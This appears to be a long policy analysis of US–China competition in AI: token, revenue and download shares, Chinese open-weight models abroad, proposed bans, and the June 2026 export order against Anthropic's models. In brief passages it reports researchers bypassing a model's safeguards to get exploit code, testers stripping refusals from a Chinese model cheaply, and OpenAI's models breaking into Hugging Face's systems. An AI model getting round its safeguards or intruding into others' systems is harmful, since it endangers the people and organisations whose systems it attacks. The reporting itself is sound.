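Token share doesn't account for price. Suppose Chinese models process 60 percent of tokens at $0.50 per million and American models process the other 40 percent at $5. For every million tokens, customers pay 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30 for the Chinese models and 0.4 × $5 = $2.00 for the American ones. Chinese models then have 60 percent of the tokens but 0.30/2.30, or 13 percent, of the revenue.

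More generally, if China's share of tokens is *s* and American tokens cost *k* times as much, China's share of revenue is

*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

| American price as a multiple of the Chinese price (*k*) | Chinese revenue share with 60% of tokens | Chinese revenue share with 85% of tokens | Token share China needs for half the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 65% | 75% |
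| 10 | 13% | 36% | 91% |
| 30 | 5% | 16% | 97% |

The larger multiples are realistic for the most expensive models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that token counts understate the share of companies whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. According to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese open models grew to over half of its use.

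刘 also gives figures for spending on OpenRouter, where Anthropic's Claude models lead in most types of task. In writing code to a specification, Claude Opus 5.5 receives 22 percent of spending. DeepSeek's most popular model receives 5 percent, though it processed 31 percent of all tokens on the service that week. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is second, with 10 percent, so customers do pay for some Chinese models.

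Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, or 9 percent of the total for all eight. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* points out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. Correcting for this difference would change the ratio somewhat, but nowhere near enough to put China ahead.

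Revenue has the opposite bias to token counts. It excludes free use. It also excludes most use of open models, because customers pay whoever hosts the model rather than its developer.

### Downloads, users and surveys

On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads in 2025, or 41 percent of the total, according to Rhodium Group. American models had about 1.6 billion, or 31 percent. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 1.4 billion, well over twice as many as Meta's models.

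A download may come from a hobbyist who never runs the model, a server that fetches the same file repeatedly, or a company about to serve a million customers. Downloads also measure only open models, because closed models can't be downloaded. The shares depend on the method too. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* gives a download share of 17.1 percent for Chinese models and 15.8 percent for American ones, which keeps Chinese models ahead but narrows the gap to 1.3 percentage points.

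Developers make derivatives by training existing models further. BestHub, citing Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 63 percent of new derivatives in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Derivatives are better evidence of a developer ecosystem than downloads, because making one takes work, but many are probably used only by their makers.

Counts of chatbot visits and users cover the ordinary customers whom OpenRouter and Hugging Face miss. But website visit counts leave out phone apps and assistants built into other software. Companies' own user numbers, like Microsoft's national adoption rates, count light and heavy users equally. Microsoft's rates also show where users live but not whose model they use.

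Business surveys can record which suppliers a company pays, but a company that sends 99 percent of its work to one model and 1 percent to another may appear as a customer of both. The manager who responds may also name Amazon without knowing that Amazon is running a DeepSeek model. User counts and surveys would probably show a larger American share outside China than OpenRouter's data does, because most people choose a chatbot they have heard of and never see token prices.

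### What nobody can see

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its use leaves no public trace. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, commercial models' safety rules blocked the company's requests for help. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from China's Zhipu AI, on its own machines to contain the attack, according to Rhodium Group. This use would not appear in OpenRouter's token counts or Zhipu's revenue. Because the most popular open models are Chinese, such private use must make China's share of models look smaller than it is.

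AI use inside China is very large, and outsiders can see little of it. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, compares about 140 trillion tokens processed in China with about 3 trillion a day on OpenRouter in spring 2026. If both are daily figures, as the comparison implies, China was processing more than 40 times as many tokens as OpenRouter. Including these tokens in a world total would greatly raise China's share, but it would not measure foreign adoption.

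The laboratories' internal use is also hidden. When a company runs an unreleased model for research, no customer pays for the tokens and no public count includes them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed electricity capacity into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That is about as much computing power as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, if Epoch's median estimate of chip smuggling is right. No public figure shows how much of OpenAI's capacity served customers and how much went to training and research.

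### Which rankings hold up

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power, Nvidia and Huawei only | 2026 | 96% | 4% |
| Computing power by location | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Computing power by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, top nine models | 16–22 November 2026 | 15% | 85% |
| Downloads on Hugging Face | 2025 | 31% | 41% |
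| Revenue of eight leading developers | October 2026 | About 91% | About 9% |

America leads in chips whether one measures by units, computing power, revenue, ownership or location, and the errors in the data are far too small to reverse this. Its lead in clouds is nearly as secure. China leads in open-weight models by downloads and by derivatives. The data don't support an overall ranking of the two countries in models, because China is ahead in tokens processed through OpenRouter and America is far ahead in revenue.

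Someone with the adoption-first view should measure how much use in countries other than the United States and China would be hard to move to another supplier. That includes chips and clouds in those countries, as well as derivatives, because people have built on them. It excludes most of OpenRouter's tokens, because developers there can switch models quickly. By this standard, America's position is better than headlines about Chinese tokens suggest, although derivatives are a reason for concern.

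Testing the frontier-first view requires a count of the computing power that each country's best laboratories can use, including what they rent abroad, what they get from smuggled chips and what they use for unreleased models. Epoch's ownership figures are the nearest substitute, but they credit rented computing power to its owner instead of the laboratory using it. Supporters who claim only that customers follow capability should also accept revenue as a test, since it shows whether people will pay more for the best model, as they have so far.

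Foreign market share does not measure how widely AI has spread within a country. The number of tokens processed inside each country would be a reasonable first measure if both countries published it by industry, although a factory can use many tokens without changing how it makes anything.

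## Chinese open-weight models abroad and the American response

China's clearest lead in AI is in open-weight models, which earn their developers little directly and cannot be recalled once released. If the adoption-first view holds even here, China should get some identifiable benefit from giving the models away.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi

DeepSeek started the trend in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. According to *China's open-source bet*, R1 matched the best American systems, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and other Chinese companies followed, including Alibaba with Qwen, Moonshot with Kimi and Zhipu with GLM.

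American companies quickly adopted Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company favoured Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service chatbot because Qwen was "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source, Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). Digital Watch's *China gains ground in global AI race* reports that Pinterest uses Chinese models for recommendations and shopping.

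Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington in July 2026. Within a day of its launch, it became the first Chinese model to top a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But British and American government testers found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

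The best evidence of how companies use these models comes from two committees of the US House of Representatives, which questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

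Some national projects also build on Qwen. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based early versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on open models from Meta and Google. In late 2025 it used Qwen for a new version. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi used Qwen for K2 Think, a reasoning model they released in September 2025. Using Qwen did not place either country in a Chinese bloc, since both buy American chips and have close ties with Washington.

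Developers in poorer countries have made similar choices. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes Sunflower, a multilingual model from Uganda that its developer built on Qwen 3. For newer work the developer used Google's open-weight Gemma, whose smaller versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text. Speech matters where many people cannot read. Munga therefore warns against reading the use of Chinese models as "choosing China". Developers are using the models China offers and will switch if something else suits them better.

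### Why people choose them

Price is the obvious reason to use Chinese open-weight models. In July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Fable therefore cost more than three times as much as K3 and 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4. These multiples overstate the savings when a cheaper model needs more tokens or attempts to finish a task. But a company summarising customer calls doesn't need a frontier model and can save money by using a cheaper one.

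Customers also want to customise the model. Anyone with the weights can train it further on their own data, as Airbnb and Sunflower's developer did, while a closed model's provider decides how far customers can customise it.

Being able to keep data on one's own machines matters more than usual when the developer is Chinese, and the House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The largest models are harder to self-host. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it on their own infrastructure, so most will have to rely on a cloud company.

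Finally, nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model. An essay on the legal website Lawfare argues that governments everywhere notice when Washington shows that access to a commercial model can end overnight. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's foreign users was an example. An open-weight model offers good protection against such a cutoff, but only to people who hold the weights and have the chips to run them. Someone who uses Kimi K3 through an American cloud provider could still lose access if the provider dropped the model.

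### Income and Moonshot's licence

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Openness made Moonshot famous. It also let other companies serve demand that Moonshot could not meet itself, because it had so few chips that it paused new sign-ups after K3's launch.

The drawback is that those other companies collect the money. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese developer. Moonshot tried to fix this with K3's licence. A company that sells access to models, and whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Earlier Kimi licences had only asked large users to display the model's name. Companies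 that run K3 for their own purposes still pay nothing.

Almost every cloud provider that resells models is above the threshold. If one charges Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens and gives Moonshot a fifth, Moonshot earns $3 per million tokens without using its own chips. The actual terms are private, but Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter at the end of July, most of them at Moonshot's own price for input. Hosts have often undercut each other on older open models. The matching prices for K3 could mean that the hosts were paying Moonshot a share, or just that K3 is expensive to run.

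Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and Fortune reported in July that it had exceeded $200 million. But the House chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state investment and subsidised computing help them sustain. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also finds it uncertain whether their various business strategies can last.

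If a host refuses to pay, Moonshot cannot shut off the host's copy of the model. It can sue or withhold its next model. Withholding the model is probably the more effective threat, because a host with an outdated model loses customers. The licence brings in money only as long as Moonshot keeps releasing models that hosts want.

Charging hosts also makes Moonshot easier to punish. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official whom Interconnected cites, doubts that courts would let the US government ban a plain download, since it may count as an exempt transfer of information. But a contract between Moonshot and an American cloud company is clearly a business transaction. The Commerce Department could try to block it under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

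### Reputation, outside help and influence

In a March 2026 paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen argue that open models are becoming a critical part of how the United States and China wield soft power, meaning influence through attraction instead of force. The paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, recommends that Washington support open models more strongly, recalibrate export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences.

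Beijing tries to use open models to win goodwill. Xi Jinping attended Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026, as K3 was launching. He repeated China's promises to support open source and to treat AI as an international public good (Lim and Wen, 2026, *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*). China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization there.

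Giving up control of its models hurts China's reputation less than its income, because a model is more attractive when its developer can't withdraw it. But China gets credit only if people know where the model came from. Cursor's users did not know that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and Airbnb's guests presumably don't think about Alibaba when they ask for a refund. China probably gets more credit from developers and officials than from the much larger number of people who use the finished products.

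Another possible gain is free engineering, since Alibaba can learn from any derivative of its Qwen models that the maker publishes. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements that lead to more adoption. Luong counted over 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face in March 2026, and Munga puts the number above 150,000 by November, compared with 83,000 for Google's models.

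Competitors, including American ones, can also benefit from open Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own open model, Inkling. Databricks, an American host, forbids customers to use Kimi models or their output to build competing products, which suggests concern about this kind of use. Businesses like Airbnb have no reason to publish their customised versions. A Chinese developer also learns nothing from queries sent to a copy on someone else's server, whereas the provider of a closed service can study how customers use it. The number of derivatives therefore overstates how much they help Chinese developers.

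Influence over what users read is the one gain that may increase because nobody can withdraw the weights. The China Media Project found that a Ugandan chatbot based on Qwen 3 repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. The slant stays in every copy without further effort from Beijing, unless someone trains it out. But Beijing can do little to update downloaded copies, so they will still give the old official line if it changes.

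Some Chinese researchers hope that foreign users will come to depend on Chinese AI. In the foreword to their report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) quote researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". DoorDash's estimates suggest the binding is still weak. The company estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

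### Signs of closing

Chinese laboratories are already becoming less open. Alibaba has tried keeping its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. MiniMax allows free use of its M2.7 model only for personal, non-profit and research purposes, according to BestHub.

The Chinese government may restrict open-weight releases further. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. They think Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power. If so, Beijing would have less reason to support them once China had enough chips.

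Keeping the weights of their best models private would give Chinese companies more revenue and more control over foreign users. It would also remove two of the reasons foreigners chose Chinese models, the right to modify them and the security of holding a copy. Older releases would remain in use but would lose value as new models appeared. China cannot have the full benefits of both openness and control, and so far it has mostly had those of openness.

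### American open models

Some Americans want to win these users back with open models of their own. In the summer of 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which he had first called the "American DeepSeek Project" (its founding post is Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*). The project, a campaign with no laboratory of its own, calls for several American laboratories that each train open models on at least 10,000 leading-edge GPUs. American companies have since invested heavily in open models, but competition from China gave them plenty of reason to do so even without the campaign.

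OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, as Lambert noted. It gave users an American option but did not restore the American lead. More than a year later, the best American open model placed tenth in the ranking that the House committees consulted, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

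Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron family of open models, agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion to license technology from the startup Poolside and hire more than 100 of its engineers. Nvidia aims to produce an open model that can compete with DeepSeek and Kimi, according to *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's Global Times that draws on The Wall Street Journal.

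In October the New York company Reflection AI released Beam, which it said scored about as well as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhipu had replaced that model two months earlier, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). But Reflection has agreements to supply the US Departments of Energy and War, so Beam may find users who cannot consider a Chinese model.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, comes much closer to the Chinese leader. Amazon (2026) compared it with other open models on public and private tests, including these three:

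| Model | Developer | DeepSWE (software engineering) | AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Amazon's private software test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 74.2 | 70.0 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu (China) | 69.5 | 62.2 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 67.3 | 45.6 | 51.3 |
| Beam | Reflection AI (US) | 42.0 | 48.5 | 26.4 |
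| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's full comparison, while Ergo wins on all three of Amazon's private ones. Amazon considers its private tests more objective because it keeps their data out of training. The private tests also consist of the kind of work Amazon itself does. On the private software test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and Kimi $1.58, so the Chinese price advantage disappeared there.

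Ergo is too new for anyone to know whether users will switch. Amazon also earns money by hosting DeepSeek, so it can profit whichever country's model its customers prefer. The best evidence that an American open model can win a user from a Chinese one is still that Sunflower's developer chose Gemma, mostly for reasons other than leaderboard rankings.

### The bans that officials considered

Other Americans want to exclude Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, an important opponent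 of the plans, had left by the time K3 appeared.

K3's success revived the idea. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which Moonshot denied, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), thought Fable had probably come out too late to contribute much to K3's training. Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

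The technology industry objected. Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argued for open models, and 179 companies signed an appeal against restricting Chinese ones. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later. Anthropic, which did not sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Both sides have commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheap open models while Nvidia and cloud providers earn money from running them.

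The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. Its August framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The threats may have made some cautious companies avoid Chinese models, but the models' token usage on OpenRouter was still growing rapidly in November.

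A ban would have had uneven effects. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* predicts that a rushed ban would fail because downloaded weights cannot be recalled. That argument holds for small models that a company can run in its own office. But most people need a cloud provider to run K3, and the big providers are American. A rule against hosting it could therefore affect users in Nairobi as well as New York, at least until Chinese or local data centres had enough chips to replace American ones. But the rule would also show that relying on American clouds is risky.

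### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published the results of their investigation. The chairmen compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

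The comparison is only partly convincing. Most of DoorDash's models would be far easier to replace than a radio on a mast. But Chinese models are harder to find, because a developer can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product, as Anysphere did. The chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, would address this problem without forbidding anything.

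Their other main proposals are a national effort to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) also reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The ban would still let Airbnb use Qwen for customer service. These are recommendations, and no effect on companies' choices is known yet.

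Some of the dangers the chairmen describe would remain even if every American company stopped using Chinese models. For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced how often Zhipu's newest model refused harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The chairmen also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Excluding these models from federal contracts would not stop criminals from using them or give a developer in Kampala a reason to download an American one.

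## Whether foreign dependence on a country's AI gives it leverage

Supporters of the adoption-first view often assume that a country gains influence over the customers who depend on its AI. Open-weight models don't test this assumption well, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. An American company can withdraw a closed model at any time, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic do so worldwide.

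### Hubs, panopticons and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to become centralised as they grow. New users join the network that already has the most members, and operators send traffic through a few hubs because that is cheaper. The companies only want efficiency or profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against other countries.

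A government can collect the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also stop others from using the hub or penalise them for doing so, which is the chokepoint effect. Both require physical or legal control over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that can compel the company running it. If several countries share control, they have to cooperate. In 2019 the United States and its allies could watch and exclude users of SWIFT, the messaging network for banks. The US government could also demand foreigners' records from American internet companies, but it had no institutions for making those companies cut foreigners off.

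Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has so many sellers that there is no single point of access to control.

Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a government can use a product as a chokepoint only if three things are true:

1. The supplier can exclude the user.
2. The user cannot soon replace the product with something good enough.
3. The government can make the supplier act.

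Even a company with a market share of only 10 percent can give its government a lot of leverage if nobody else makes anything comparable.

A government can monitor foreign users of its country's AI more easily than it can cut them off, because monitoring only requires that their data pass through the company's computers and that the government be able to demand it. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. This is a reasonable security measure, but it creates records that a government could demand. A foreign ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines creates no such records in America.

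### Which layers pass the test

| What the foreign customer relies on | Can the supplier exclude the customer? | Can the customer replace it soon? | Can the government direct the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already delivered | Barely | Rarely | Yes, with little effect |
| Chips still to be delivered | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Rented cloud computing | Yes | Depends on how much the customer has built there | Yes, though the law was unclear |
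| Closed model | Yes | Often, unless the work needs the frontier | Yes in June 2026, on disputed authority |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | No | Usually | Only for future releases |

A chip in a data centre in Riyadh keeps working after its owner falls out with the US government. The seller can withhold repairs and software updates, but its main threat is to refuse the next order, which works slowly. If chip performance doubles every two years, a country cut off from new chips will, after four years, have a quarter of the computing power of a country that replaced the same number of chips with new ones.

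Future chip supplies still give the United States the most leverage, because Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's and the US government has a routine way of stopping sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends chip exporters private "is-informed" letters, which require a licence for particular transactions. American control is incomplete, however, because Nvidia relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch equipment.

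A cloud company can cut off a customer's access faster than a chipmaker can deprive a customer of chips, and a customer with years of data and software on one cloud may need months to move. But the government's authority to order such a cutoff was weak. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS's rule of November 2026 now covers remote access to chips directly.

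Foreign dependence on an open-weight model gives a government leverage only if the customer runs the model on someone else's cloud, and that leverage belongs to the cloud company's government rather than the developer's.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reports that the prompt amounted to "fix this code" (CEPA).

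On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which is quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick required an "individually-validated license", rather than imposing an outright ban, before Anthropic provided either model to any other country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick mentioned a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but gave Anthropic no details.

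Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. The partners were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, so foreign partners had to wait. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

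OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each one. The government had given Anthropic an order two weeks earlier, but this time a request was apparently enough. Washington later lifted this restriction too.

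The government did get concessions from the episode, but they came from an American company. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised officials earlier access to important new models, and computing power for their own tests. Washington asked foreign governments for nothing, so although the episode is good evidence that it can cut them off, it does little to show that it can get them to do what it wants.

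### Washington's power over the company

The government's order was only a letter, but it made an American internet company stop serving foreigners, which Farrell and Newman had not thought possible in 2019. At a congressional hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026).

It is less clear whether the letter was lawful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's authority plausible. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more doubtful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, such as handing over source code, but a Fable user receives only answers, not the model's code or weights. The government could reply that someone with enough answers can use them to train a copy. The essay finds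 this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though people can reverse-engineer it with effort.

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, yet he applied it to the whole world. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly because it believed Lutnick had exceeded his authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A government that can shut down a service before the legal arguments are settled has plenty of power in an emergency, but a court could still take that power away.

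The reach of export law may also explain why the order singled out foreigners. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. According to press reports he cites, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. They then used export controls, which apply to foreigners, because no other law could stop the service so quickly. His reading fits the outcome, since Americans lost access too.

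That outcome would make a poor threat, because a government would hesitate to disconnect its own hospitals and banks to punish France. But the 26 June list of exempt partners showed that Anthropic could restore Mythos to some organisations and not others. A future government could use such a list to favour some allies over others, at least for models with few enough customers to check.

### How much users lost

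The episode was a weak test of whether users could replace the models. Fable had been public for only three days when it became unavailable, so few businesses could have built much on it, although Kohli (2026) wrote in an NDTV opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, that businesses around the world had built their workflows on the model. Customers could also go back to Anthropic's earlier models, so for 18 days most of them lost only Fable's advantage over the model they had used the previous week.

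Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, found that other models could also do the task that worried officials. Several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes from the reversal that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere.

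Mythos was harder to replace. Shortly before the order, Anthropic had extended access to an earlier Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing Mythos 5 weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Christakis criticises Europeans who said they were better off without such models, arguing that banks and hospitals need them to find security holes before attackers do. Leverage at the model layer thus seems to depend on how much better frontier models are than the alternatives. A foreign cyber-defence agency loses much more when Washington cuts off access than a customer with routine work does.

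### Announcements and measured use

Foreign politicians reacted within hours. Christakis reports that the French politician Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, a French AI developer, and that Jean-Luc Mélenchon, from the opposite end of the political spectrum, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesperson said the order further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. In Britain, Key (2026) asked in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* whether the country was ready to be cut out of the latest technology. These statements might lead to new spending, but they do not show that anyone has changed which AI they use.

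Rival suppliers saw a sales opportunity. The day after the order, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 as a model that anyone could download and run in any country. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to American policy. The order may well have affected their timing and marketing, but Zhipu could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day.

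Some customers were also moving to Chinese models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) mentions that the startup Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek and that Coinbase and Shopify were using Chinese models. All three wanted to cut costs, and would have wanted to even without the order.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter, which looks more like measured evidence. But those models already accounted for 61 percent of the top models' tokens in February, four months before the order. Their share has grown since, but Kimi K3 also came out in that time. American companies on OpenRouter have turned to Chinese models too, though they have much less reason than foreigners to fear an export control.

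A better test would compare American and foreign customers of the same American models before and after June. Both groups lost Fable for the same 18 days, but the order gave foreigners more reason to expect another cutoff. If foreigners then moved away from American models faster than Americans did, fear of dependence would be a likely cause. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

### Why using leverage wears it out

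Suppose a foreign bank would lose $10 million if its American AI supplier cut it off, and a tested backup would reduce the loss to $1 million. The backup costs $300,000 a year. If the bank thinks a cutoff has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the backup saves it an average of only $90,000 a year, so the bank doesn't buy it. After seeing a cutoff elsewhere, the bank might raise its estimate to 5 percent. The backup would then save an average of $450,000 a year, so the bank would buy it. The next American threat to cut the bank off would put $1 million at risk instead of $10 million.

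Leverage is therefore greatest over customers who do not expect it to be used. Farrell and Newman similarly predicted that the more a powerful state exploits a network, the more other countries will work to get out of it. They thought allies were the most dangerous defectors because they can build alternatives. In their example from the chip industry, the American decision to cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE seems to have pushed Beijing to rely less on foreign chips.

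William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, sees the same pattern in earlier technologies such as night-vision equipment and communications satellites. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that controls that are too strict encourage buyers to switch and other countries to develop substitutes, while controls that are too loose let the technology reach China and Russia, and he doubts there is a right answer.

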